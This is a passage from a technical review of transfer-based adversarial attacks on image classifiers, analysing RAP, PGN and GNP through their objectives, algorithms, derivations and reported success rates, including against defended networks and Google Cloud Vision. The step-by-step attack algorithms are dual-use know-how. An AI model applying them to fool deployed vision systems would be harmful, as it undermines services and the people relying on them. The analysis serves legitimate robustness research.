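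In the later version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive updates, and compared it with the success rate on Inception v3. They interpret a high similarity as a sign that an attack keeps following directions it has already found and settles too early, and a low one as a sign of aimless oscillation. RAP had a similarity of 0.10 and a success rate of 70.2%, PGN 0.25 and 86.3%, FEM 0.38 and 89.4%, and TPA 0.88 and 60.5%. An intermediate similarity does seem best here, but FEM, which has the highest success rate, is the attack that uses plain averaging. The pattern is also weak evidence because it rests on only four attacks, which differ in many other ways. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, saw more similar directions as a reason why momentum helps.

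The small gains that Wang and He found beyond 20 points do not settle whether later samples are redundant either. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so returns would diminish even if every point carried new information. A better test would hold the number of points fixed and change where they lie, as Qiu and colleagues do when they use gradients from earlier steps to move the sample points towards lower loss.

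## Raising the lowest loss nearby: reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP)

Random points around an image seldom reveal the few directions in which its loss may fall fastest. An attacker can instead use gradients to find the neighbour with the lowest loss, and then try to raise the loss there. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, built an attack on this idea. RAP looks for an adversarial example whose worst neighbour still has a high loss:

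$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le r} J(x^{adv} + n, y) .$$

The inner perturbation $n$ lowers the loss that the attacker wants to raise. It pushes the image back towards its correct label, which is why Qin and colleagues call it a reverse adversarial perturbation.

### The inner loop, the outer step and the late start

Each iteration begins with $n = 0$ and takes $S$ small steps downhill:

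$$n \leftarrow n - \frac{r}{S} \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + n, y)\right) .$$

The attack then computes one more gradient at the low point it has found, but applies the resulting step to the adversarial example itself:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + n, y)\right)\right] .$$

This works because moving the image slightly moves its neighbours by the same amount. If one neighbour clearly has the lowest loss, a small move changes the lowest loss nearby by as much as it changes the loss at that neighbour, so the attack should follow the gradient there. The next iteration discards $n$ and searches again. RAP changes only where the attack takes its gradient, so an attacker can add it to MI-FGSM or to attacks that randomly resize or shift the image.

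Qin and colleagues found that RAP did worse than the attack without it in early iterations. They suggest that looking for a flat region is not useful while the image barely fools even the surrogate. Their late-start version therefore runs the ordinary attack for the first 100 of 400 iterations, then turns on the inner loop.

Like SAM, RAP updates the original point using the gradient at the worst point nearby, but it raises the lowest loss nearby, whereas SAM lowers the highest. SAM takes one step to find the worst point, within a Euclidean ball, while RAP takes several, within a limit on each pixel. Qin and colleagues do not cite SAM, but Qiu and colleagues describe RAP as an adaptation of SAM's framework.

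### An implicit penalty on the gradient norm

For a small radius, one can replace the loss near the adversarial example by a straight-line approximation. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x^{adv}$. Then

$$\min_{\|n\|_\infty \le r} J(x^{adv} + n, y) \approx J(x^{adv}, y) + \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le r} g^\top n = J(x^{adv}, y) - r \, \|g\|_1 .$$

The last equality holds because each pixel can move by at most $r$, and the loss falls most when every pixel moves by the full $r$ against the sign of its gradient. Pixel $i$ then contributes $-r|g_i|$. The $L_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the infinity norm, which means that $\|g\|_1$ is the largest value of $g^\top n$ when no entry of $n$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the neighbourhood were a Euclidean ball, the penalty would be $r\|g\|_2$.

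RAP is therefore already a gradient-norm penalty for small $r$, with the radius as the weight. The update agrees with this. With a single inner step, the outer gradient is

$$\nabla J(x^{adv} - r \, \text{sign}(g), y) \approx g - r H \, \text{sign}(g),$$

which is the gradient of $J - r\|g\|_1$ wherever no pixel's gradient changes sign. The attack penalises the norm without computing the Hessian, just as SAM does for weights. The choice of norm matters, since two gradients of equal Euclidean length can have very different $L_1$ norms. In the standard test bed, a gradient spread evenly over all pixel values has an $L_1$ norm about 518 times that of a gradient confined to one value, so RAP penalises the spread-out gradient far more.

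The approximation uses only the slope at the centre, so it can miss a sharp peak. In the one-dimensional example, for images 0.05 from the top of each peak and $r = 0.1$, the linear formula gives 9.375 for the sharp peak and 8.975 for the flat one. The true lowest losses are 8.875 and 8.955, so the formula ranks the sharp peak higher even though the flat one has the higher lowest loss. RAP takes its gradient at the displaced point, so that gradient reflects some of the curvature that the formula omits.

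The formula may also explain why a late start helps. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's raw scores grows with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Near the clean image, $p$ is usually close to 1, so this gradient is small. As the attack lowers $p$, the loss and the gradient both tend to grow, so penalizing the gradient works against raising the loss. Once $p$ is near 0, $1 - p$ hardly changes, and the penalty depends mostly on how the network's outputs vary with its input.

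### A radius as large as the budget

Qin and colleagues set $r$ to 16/255 in most experiments, the same as the budget $\varepsilon$. The neighbourhood then always includes the original image, so the lowest loss nearby can never exceed the original image's loss, which is usually low. At this radius the attack cannot achieve its stated goal of keeping the loss high even at the worst neighbour.

The inner loop takes only eight steps and may not find the true minimum, but it probably reaches images that the surrogate classifies correctly again. Any benefit must then come from the direction of the outer steps, which make the perturbation harder to undo, rather than from a neighbourhood of uniformly high loss. Even so, larger radii generally helped when Qin and colleagues varied the radius from 2/255 to 20/255 in targeted tests, though the gains levelled off on some targets. They recommend 12/255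 or 16/255.

The RAP paper also tested whether the loss was flatter around its adversarial examples by moving them along 20 random directions and averaging the change in loss. The average change was smaller with RAP. Random directions are likely to miss the steepest falls, so this test measures something closer to average-case flatness than to the worst-case flatness that RAP optimises.

### Results

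The main experiments used the 1,000 images of the ImageNet-compatible set, with a budget of 16/255, steps of 2/255 and 400 iterations, far more than the usual ten. The surrogates were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, and each also served as a target for the others. Qin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, and targeted ones, where the model must return a wrong label chosen in advance. For targeted attacks, the objective replaces $J$ with the negated loss for the chosen label.

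The table gives success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The combined attack adds random resizing and shifting to momentum.

| Attack without RAP | Goal | Target | Without RAP | RAP | RAP, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Untargeted | DenseNet-121 | 85.8 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| MI-FGSM | Untargeted | VGG-16 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 94.5 |
| MI-FGSM | Untargeted | Inception v3 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
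| MI-FGSM | Targeted | DenseNet-121 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 29.6 |
| MI-FGSM | Targeted | Inception v3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Combined | Targeted | DenseNet-121 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 88.5 |
| Combined | Targeted | Inception v3 | 10.9 | 28.3 | 33.2 |

Over all twelve pairs of surrogate and target, RAP without the late start raised untargeted success by 16.3 percentage points when added to MI-FGSM and by 9.6 points when added to I-FGSM. But from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, adding RAP to I-FGSM slightly lowered success, from 53.7% to 53.0%. Targeted transfer from the weaker surrogates also stayed rare. Even with the combined attack and a late start, images made on Inception v3 produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 only 7.5% of the time.

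RAP's inner loop uses many extra gradient evaluations, so a fair comparison should give the other attack more computation too. Qin and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they changed the combined targeted attack to average the gradient over ten random resizings at every step, which takes about 4,000 gradient evaluations per image. This raised success on Inception v3 only from 10.9% to 11.2%, while RAP reached 28.3% with about 3,600 evaluations. The difference was much smaller on DenseNet-121, where the averaged attack reached 76.9% and RAP 78.2%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, reaching 32.8% on Inception v3 and 86.1% on DenseNet-121.

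They also compared the late-start version with variance tuning, both on top of the combined attack. The late-start version did better by an average of 6.7 points for targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, it led by only 96.9% to 95.8%, although there was little room for improvement.

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, RAP with a late start raised the combined attack's untargeted success rate from 27.9% to 42.7%, but its targeted success rate only from 0.4% to 1.7%. In a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, the target label was among the ten labels returned for 342 of 500 images with RAP, compared with 232 without it.

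### How many iterations RAP needs

The results depend considerably on the number of iterations. The next table gives the untargeted success rates, in per cent, of MI-FGSM when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The radius is 16/255 and each inner search takes eight steps, so RAP uses nine gradient evaluations per iteration.

| Iterations | MI-FGSM | RAP | RAP evaluations | RAP, late start | Late-start evaluations |
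|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.3 | 45.2 | 90 | 87.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 900 | 85.4 | 100 |
| 200 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 1,800 | 90.8 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 85.8 | 95.0 | 3,600 | 96.1 | 2,800 |

At the usual ten iterations, adding RAP roughly halves an attack's success rate, and at 100 it only matches the attack without it. MI-FGSM does not improve with more iterations, so extra iterations alone do not explain RAP's advantage at 400. At 200 iterations, RAP with a late start has nearly the same success rate as plain RAP and needs just over half the computation. Even so, the full late-start attack uses 280 times as many gradient evaluations as ten-step MI-FGSM, and Ge and colleagues measured RAP as about seven times slower than their own attack, PGN.

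Qin and colleagues tested late starts in targeted attacks, delaying the inner loop by 25 to 200 iterations. Success generally rose with the delay, then levelled off beyond 100 iterations. They also varied the number of inner steps at a fixed radius, making each step smaller as the number grew. Success rose with the number of steps, up to the largest number they tried, which had a step size of 2/255.

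The early weakness shows the tension between keeping the loss high and flattening its surroundings. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes doing both at once as a significant challenge. RAP's late start pursues the two goals one after the other.

### Where RAP falls short

RAP helps little against some defences. Qin and colleagues computed perturbations on four surrogates together and tested them on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding late-start RAP to the combined attack raised the success rate only from 32.4% to 34.4%. Against a network with feature denoising, which adds blocks that average features over the whole image, the rate rose from 44.1% to 44.4%. They suggest that these blocks smooth the decision boundary, and that the 16/255 budget may be too small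 to escape local optima on a model trained against perturbations of that size. With a budget of 20/255, the gain grew to 2.4 points, which fits the second explanation without ruling out the first.

Later papers disagree about RAP's success against networks with ensemble adversarial training. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and an adversarially trained Inception v3 as the target, Ge and colleagues report a success rate of 56.9% for RAP, much higher than their 22.6% for MI-FGSM. Qiu and colleagues report only 16.3% for RAP, which is lower than their 22.4% for MI-FGSM. The two MI-FGSM figures are almost identical, so the target and images are unlikely to be the cause of the disagreement. Both groups used 400 iterations and a late start at 100, but they may have added RAP to different underlying attacks, and its results depend heavily on that choice.

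Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, object to concentrating on the worst neighbour. They argue that a neighbourhood often contains a few extremely sharp regions, that the gradient leads the search into them, and that raising the loss there leaves the rest of the surface steep. Their own attack, ResPA, chooses the displaced point using the difference between the current gradient and a running average of past ones. The objection applies better to a rough search than to the max-min criterion, because raising the true minimum raises the lower bound on the loss at every neighbour. Their evidence is also indirect, because they did not compare ResPA with RAP, and ResPA beat PGN by only 0.3 to 1.0 points on average across three surrogates.

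Qiu and colleagues raise a different problem, that RAP's updates swing between different worst points. They infer this from the low similarity of its successive gradients. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, have losses of 5.0 and 5.2, and any step that raises one by 0.4 lowers the other by 0.4. RAP first raises A, giving 5.4 and 4.8. B now has the lower loss, so the next step raises B and returns both losses to their starting values. The attack can repeat this indefinitely because its steps have a fixed size.

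An attack can swing like this even when it is close to the best solution. In the example, the highest possible value of the lowest loss is 5.1, where A and B are equal, and the attack keeps moving around that point. Ties between worst points are common at the solution of a max-min problem, and near a tie a small move can change which neighbour is worst. Momentum should help, since the opposing gradients partly cancel in its running total. RAP improved MI-FGSM more than I-FGSM, although other differences between the two attacks could explain that.

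Searching harder for the worst point may not help either. Qiu and colleagues tried one to four inner steps on a related problem, raising the lowest average loss among small regions near the image. More inner steps made the attack converge more slowly and transfer less well, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found for RAP. The objectives differ, and Qin and colleagues ran 400 outer iterations, which gave the attack more time to converge with a stronger inner search.

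## Penalising the largest gradient norm nearby: PGN and GNP

For a small radius, RAP amounts to a penalty on the gradient norm, although its objective contains no such term. Ge and colleagues put the penalty into the objective itself. They assume that, of two adversarial examples made from the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient norm in its neighbourhood is likely to transfer better. Their attack, penalising gradient norm (PGN), therefore sets out to solve

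$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \max_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 \right] .$$

PGN and GNP penalise the largest gradient norm nearby instead of the mean because an average can hide a sharp region. Finding the steepest point in the neighbourhood would take a separate search at every step, so both methods simplify the problem to require only ordinary gradients.

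### From the penalty to two gradients

The first simplification replaces the steepest point by a random point $x'$ in the neighbourhood. Ge and colleagues also evaluate the loss there, on the grounds that raising the loss at $x'$ and raising it at $x^{adv}$ should have the same effect if the two are close together. The attack now maximises

$$J(x', y) - \lambda \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 .$$

To climb this, the attacker needs its gradient. Write $g'$ for the gradient of the loss at $x'$ and $H$ for the Hessian there. The squared norm $g'^\top g'$ has gradient $2Hg'$, and taking the square root divides this by $2\|g'\|_2$. The gradient of the norm is therefore $Hg'/\|g'\|_2$, and the gradient of the whole objective is

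$$g' - \lambda H \frac{g'}{\|g'\|_2} .$$

The Hessian appears only in a product with one vector, so a finite difference can replace it, as in the method of Zhao and colleagues for training. Let $v = -g'/\|g'\|_2$ be the downhill direction, scaled to length one. The attack takes a short step of length $\alpha$ to $x^* = x' + \alpha v$ and computes the gradient $g^*$ there. Then

$$H v \approx \frac{g^* - g'}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g' + \lambda H v \approx (1 - \delta)\, g' + \delta\, g^*, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha} .$$

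The result is a weighted sum of two gradients, one at the random point and one slightly downhill from it. Zhao and colleagues take their second gradient at a point slightly uphill, because training lowers the loss, whereas an attack raises it.

With $\delta = 0$ the penalty disappears, leaving only the gradient at the random point. With $\delta = 1$ the attack uses only the downhill gradient, much as RAP would if it started its inner search at a random point and took one step. Ge and colleagues found that transfer was best at $\delta = 0.5$, which gives the two gradients equal weight.

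### The algorithm

A single random point gives a noisy estimate, so PGN uses 20 of them at each of its ten steps:

1. Choose a random point within $r$ of the current adversarial example and compute the gradient there.
2. Move a short distance downhill from that point and compute a second gradient.
3. Average the two gradients.
4. Do the same for the other 19 random points and average all the results.
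5. Divide this average by its $L_1$ norm and add it to the momentum total, as in MI-FGSM.
6. Move every pixel of the adversarial example by 1.6/255 in the direction of the total's sign, and clip the result to the budget.

The radius is $3\varepsilon$, or 48/255. Ge and colleagues reuse 1.6/255 as the finite-difference step, so they have one fewer setting to choose. Each random point needs two gradient evaluations, so PGN uses 40 evaluations per attack step and 400 per image.

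### One update on the sharp peak

On the sharp peak of the earlier two-peak example, the gradient at a distance $u$ from the top is $-100u$. Suppose that the random point lies at $u = 0.05$, that $\alpha$ is 0.02 and that $\delta$ is 0.5, which makes $\lambda$ equal to 0.01. The gradient at the random point is $-5$, so uphill is back towards the top. A step of 0.02 downhill leads to $u = 0.07$, where the gradient is $-7$. Their average is

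$$0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times (-7) = -6 .$$

The exact formula gives the same answer. The second derivative is $-100$ and $v$ is $+1$, so the penalised gradient is $-5 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -6$. The finite difference has no error here because the loss is quadratic.

PGN averages over many such points. Suppose the current image is also at $u = 0.05$ and the radius is 0.1. The random points then range from $-0.05$ to $0.15$, so three quarters of them lie to the right of the top and one quarter to the left. The penalty adds $-1$ to the gradient at each point on the right and $+1$ at each point on the left, or $-0.5$ on average. This changes the averaged gradient from $-5$ to $-5.5$. On the flat peak, the penalty changes it from $-0.2$ to $-0.22$.

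The penalty thus strengthens the pull towards the top by 10% on both peaks, but the attack uses only its sign, so the image takes the same step as it would without the penalty. An image on the sharp peak keeps climbing it. Each step depends only on gradients near the current image, so PGN cannot compare two peaks unless its random points reach beyond the one it is on.

With more than one pixel the penalty can change the direction of the step. In the simplest case, where $H$ has no entries off its diagonal, the penalised gradient at pixel $i$ is

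$$g'_i \left( 1 - \frac{\lambda H_{ii}}{\|g'\|_2} \right) .$$

With the penalty, downward curvature makes a gradient component larger, and upward curvature makes it smaller or reverses it. If an image has two pixels with gradients 3 and 4, the norm is 5. If the loss also has an upward curvature of 600 along the first pixel, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ changes that pixel's gradient from 3 to $-0.6$. The plain attack would increase this pixel, but the penalised attack decreases it because the slope steepens quickly in the direction of higher loss. In a real image, the pixels also interact through the rest of the Hessian, which can reverse other signs.

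### What the attack maximises in practice

Averaged over random points, PGN's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ J(x', y) \right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B_r(x^{adv})} \left[ \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2 \right] .$$

This is the mean loss nearby minus a penalty on the mean gradient norm. The largest norm no longer appears, so Ge and colleagues' reason for choosing it no longer applies. Qiu and colleagues classify PGN as a worst-case method, which fits its stated objective but not its algorithm.

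An attack could follow the stated objective more closely, and with less computation, by computing gradients at all 20 random points and then taking the finite difference only at the point with the largest gradient norm. This would need 21 gradient evaluations per step instead of 40. However, the steepest of the 20 points may still be much less steep than the steepest point in the neighbourhood.

The other simplification, moving the loss term to the random point, relies on a small radius. At a radius of 48/255, a random point typically differs from the current image by about 28 brightness levels per pixel, while the perturbation budget is 16. The loss at such a point is a poor guide to the loss at the adversarial example. PGN therefore combines expected-loss sampling over a very wide neighbourhood with a gradient penalty.

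Ge and colleagues chose this radius by experiment. Attack success on ordinary targets peaked at $3\varepsilon$. On adversarially trained targets it was still rising at that radius, but beyond $4.5\varepsilon$ transfer declined on all targets. Their assumption about flatness and transfer concerns "any small radius", so the success of a large one does not directly support it.

### What exact second derivatives cost

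To use the exact penalty, the attack needs only one product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes far less computation than building the Hessian. Ge and colleagues argue that the finite difference is necessary because the exact penalty would take on the order of $n^2$ operations, where $n$ is the size of the image. This would be true if the attack had to build the Hessian, which has about 72 billion entries for an image in the standard test bed and would fill 288 gigabytes at four bytes each.

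Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute the product exactly without forming the matrix. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along $v$:

$$H v = \frac{\partial}{\partial s} \nabla J(x + s v) \Big|_{s=0} .$$

A program that computes the gradient is a sequence of simple operations, so one can differentiate each operation with respect to $s$, using the product and chain rules. The new program has about as many operations as the old one, so its time and memory grow in proportion to $n$, and the Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Pearlmutter described the procedure for a network's weights, but it also works for its inputs.

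The measured figures are somewhat higher. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog site, such products generally took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times as much memory across three kinds of network. For two transformer networks in PyTorch, a common software library, they took four to five times as long. These products were also taken with respect to the weights.

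Ge and colleagues compared the exact penalty with the finite difference in I-FGSM, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. The first four columns give success rates in per cent, and the last two give the time for 1,000 images and the memory used on one graphics card.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Seconds | MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.8 | 19.1 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 52.31 | 1,631 |
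| With exact penalty | 39.2 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 469.54 | 7,887 |
| With finite difference | 37.9 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 96.42 | 1,631 |

The exact version took nine times as long as plain I-FGSM, which is longer than the benchmark would suggest but far shorter than a running time proportional to $n^2$. It used much too little memory to hold a full Hessian, so Ge and colleagues must have computed the product by automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for derivatives. The standard result about Hessian-vector products explains the shorter than expected running time better than their own explanation, which is fast hardware and modest image sizes.

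Finite differences took about a fifth of the time and memory of the exact version and kept most of its gain. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) made a similar comparison for a gradient penalty in training. One experiment on eight graphics cards took 3 hours 14 minutes with finite differences and 8 hours 40 minutes with automatic differentiation. In a preliminary test, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, 94.20% and 94.34%. A more precise finite difference, which steps both forwards and backwards, took 4 hours 27 minutes and also made no clear difference to accuracy.

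Ge and colleagues also found that the perturbations from the exact product and the finite difference had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 over 1,000 images. If every pixel had moved by the full budget in one direction or the other, the two perturbations would disagree at about 5% of the pixels. It is hard to judge whether that is close without knowing how similar either perturbation is to one made without the penalty. All of them share the gradient at the sampled point, so they might agree at most pixels anyway.

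In a rectifier network such as Inception v3, a finite step that is not too small may describe the neighbourhood better than the exact Hessian-vector product at its centre. The loss in such a network bends downwards only at the creases between linear pieces, and the exact Hessian at a point inside a piece leaves the creases out. A finite step can cross some of them, and the difference between the gradients at its two ends then includes the bend.

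### The size of the finite-difference step

Zhao and colleagues warn against making the finite-difference step too large or too small. If it is too large, the gradient no longer changes in proportion to the distance, and if it is too small, the two gradients are almost identical. Pearlmutter adds that because computers store numbers with limited precision, adding a tiny step to a much larger number loses some of the step's digits, and subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses more.

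Ge and colleagues found that smaller steps made transfer worse. When they reduced $\alpha$ from 0.0063 (1.6/255) to 0.0001, the success rate fell from 91.6% to 86.4% on Inception v4 and from 90.6% to 84.6% on Inception-ResNet v2. At 0.00001 the rates were similar, at 85.3% and 85.0%. They explain that the two gradients become so close that the method reduces to MI-FGSM.

Since $\lambda = \delta\alpha$, making the step 63 times smaller with $\delta$ fixed also made the penalty in this experiment 63 times weaker. The decline therefore shows the effect of removing most of the penalty and does not measure the accuracy of the approximation. A test of accuracy would hold $\lambda$ at its original value, which requires $\delta$ to be about 31 at $\alpha = 0.0001$. The attack would then add 31 times the difference between two nearly equal gradients, so rounding errors could become serious, and computing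 the product exactly would be safer.

Without the penalty, PGN does not quite reduce to MI-FGSM, because it still averages over 20 random points. This version scores 85.3% on Inception v4, compared with 51.0% for MI-FGSM, which suggests that the random points account for much of PGN's advantage.

The published algorithm also scales the step differently from the derivation. The derivation divides the gradient by its Euclidean norm, but the algorithm divides by the $L_1$ norm, which is 518 times larger for a gradient spread evenly over the image. For such a gradient, the algorithm as written would move each pixel by only about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Single-precision numbers above 0.5 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so rounding would erase the step at every pixel brighter than 0.5. Since changing the step size affected transfer by five points or more on every target,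 the code that produced the results probably scales the step differently.

### Evidence that the penalty helps transfer

Before building the full attack, Ge and colleagues tested their assumption by adding the penalty to two existing attacks, estimating the largest norm from one random point at each iteration. Average success over seven targets rose by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. They say this "strongly validates" the assumption. The gains show that the penalty helps, but the assumption is about pairs of adversarial examples with different maximum gradient norms, and the test did not measure those norms.

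Their main experiment compared PGN with several other attacks. One of them, EMI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient in MI-FGSM with an average over 11 points along the direction of the previous gradient. These are the success rates in per cent with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last two targets had ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
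|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.0 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 74.8 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 41.6 | 25.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 80.7 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| RAP | 84.5 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.9 | 31.9 |
| PGN | 90.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 45.3 |

PGN has the highest success rate on every target. Each rate is an average of ten runs, with a standard deviation between runs below one point, so the randomness of the attacks cannot explain the ranking. PGN also led on every target when Ge and colleagues used Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 or ResNet-101 as the surrogate.

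PGN's advantage over RAP was larger on adversarially trained targets. When the surrogate was the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 and the target was its adversarially trained counterpart, PGN reached 66.6% and RAP 40.2%. Using three surrogates together, PGN and RAP were almost level on ResNet-101, at 94.2% and 93.5%, but PGN led by an average of 18 points on the three adversarially trained networks.

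Results on transformers were lower, as one would expect for networks so different from the surrogate. Adversarial examples made on Inception v3 had the following success rates in per cent on four of them:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 18.9 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 22.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 28.4 | 34.0 | 41.1 | 40.8 |
| RAP | 35.2 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| PGN | 44.7 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 64.5 |

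The order is the same as for convolutional targets, so PGN's gain does not depend on the target having a similar structure. But PGN still fails more than half the time on ViT, whose only convolutional layer is the one that cuts the image into patches.

Ge and colleagues also tested nine defences, most of which alter the image before classifying it, with perturbations computed on three networks. PGN averaged 77.1% and RAP 69.9%. PGN's lead was only 1.7 points against a network trained to remove perturbations, and 3.5 points against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, PGN again came first for every pair of surrogate and target.

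As with variance tuning, some of these gains overlap with those from randomly altering the image. Adding PGN to random resizing raised success on Inception v4 from 72.2% to 93.6%. Adding it to SSA, an attack that alters the image's frequency content, raised success only from 88.3% to 89.9%, slightly below the 90.6% of PGN alone. Combining PGN and SSA helped more against the adversarially trained Inception v3, where SSA alone reached 56.7%, PGN alone 64.6% and both together 69.2%.

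PGN and RAP overlap less. When Ge and colleagues added PGN's mixture of two gradients to RAP, without any random points, the success rate rose from 84.6% to 90.3% on Inception v4 and from 76.6% to 85.7% on ResNet-101. RAP already searches downhill for a low point near the image, but its search takes steps of equal size at every pixel, whereas the added downhill step is proportional to the gradient and so moves the steepest pixels furthest.

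Absolute success rates are not comparable across all of these experiments. PGN's rate against ResNet-101 was 81.2% in the main comparison and 89.1% in the test of step sizes, at what appear to be the same settings. I-FGSM's rate against ResNet-101 also differs between experiments, at 26.7% and 38.1%, but its rates against Inception v4 agree to within half a percentage point. The experiments may have used different versions of ResNet-101.

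PGN compared less favourably in the rerun by Qiu and colleagues, where FEM, which has no gradient penalty, beat it by about three points on Inception v3.

To show that PGN finds flatter maxima, Ge and colleagues plotted the surrogate's loss around adversarial examples along two random directions. For two randomly chosen images, the high-loss region was wider and smoother around PGN's examples than around those of other attacks. These plots have the same weakness as RAP's test along random directions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* reports reaching flatter maxima than PGN by penalising curvature directly.

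### GNP: a penalty at the current point

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, published a simpler version of the same idea. Their gradient norm penalty (GNP) applies to the adversarial example itself, and the attack samples no neighbours:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[ J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \|\nabla J(x^{adv}, y)\|_2 \right] .$$

The gradient of this objective has the same form as PGN's, but GNP takes its finite-difference step uphill. Let $g_1$ be the gradient at the adversarial example, and let $g_2$ be the gradient after a step of length $s$ in the direction of $g_1$. Then

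$$g_1 - \lambda H \frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|_2} \approx (1 + \beta)\, g_1 - \beta\, g_2, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s} .$$

For a quadratic loss the two formulas agree exactly. On the sharp peak at $u = 0.05$, a step of 0.02 uphill leads to $u = 0.03$, where the gradient is $-3$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the result is $1.5 \times (-5) - 0.5 \times (-3) = -6$, as before.

The two methods differ when the gradient fluctuates over short distances, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues believed it does. PGN averages its two gradients, so independent fluctuations of equal size would partly cancel, shrinking to 71% of their original size. GNP subtracts a multiple of one gradient from a larger multiple of the other. At the published value of $\beta = 0.8$, the weights are 1.8 and $-0.8$, and the same fluctuations would nearly double. The two points are close together, so their fluctuations are probably similar and the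 real difference between the methods is probably smaller. However, GNP also doesn't average over random points, which would reduce the noise.

The step has a total length of 0.01 across all pixels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image from the standard test bed, it changes each pixel by about one two-hundredth of a brightness level. GNP uses the slope in this extremely small region, whereas PGN's random points differ from the current image by tens of levels. GNP therefore fits poorly in the group where Qiu and colleagues place it with PGN.

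Wu, Luo and Wunsch tested GNP on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and every attack ran for 100 iterations. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over ten other networks at three budgets. The averages are recalculated from the published rates for each network, because one printed average is two points too high.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
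|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.7 | 27.5 | 48.4 |
| I-FGSM with GNP | 22.4 | 54.0 | 65.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 16.9 | 38.5 | 62.7 |
| MI-FGSM with GNP | 30.0 | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Random resizing | 27.7 | 61.2 | 87.4 |
| Random resizing with GNP | 40.5 | 71.9 | 91.6 |

GNP doubles the number of gradient evaluations, from 100 to 200 per image. The extra computation alone is unlikely to explain these gains, since MI-FGSM showed no lasting improvement when Qin and colleagues ran it for more iterations. The 27 points that GNP adds to I-FGSM at 8/255 look odd. The gain is much larger than at either of the other budgets, and I-FGSM overtakes MI-FGSM when both use GNP. Nothing in the method explains why the gain should be largest at the middle budget.

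GNP also raised the success rates of an attack that combines random resizing with shifting, by 11 to 14 points against three networks with ensemble adversarial training and three defences that preprocess the image. The baselines did not include RAP, variance tuning or any other attack that uses nearby points, so these results do not show how GNP compares with them.

The gains are surprisingly large for a penalty at a single point. As the two-peak example showed, such a penalty is the same at a sharp peak as at a flat one. Any benefit must come from its effect on the way up or on images that stop on a slope because they have reached the limit of the budget. The closest test by other researchers found a smaller benefit. Ge and colleagues' mixture without random points, which differs from GNP mainly in stepping downhill, raised MI-FGSM's success from 50.8% to 56.4% on Inception v4 and only from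 11.7% to 11.8% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Their test used a different surrogate and ten iterations instead of 100, and either could explain the smaller benefit.

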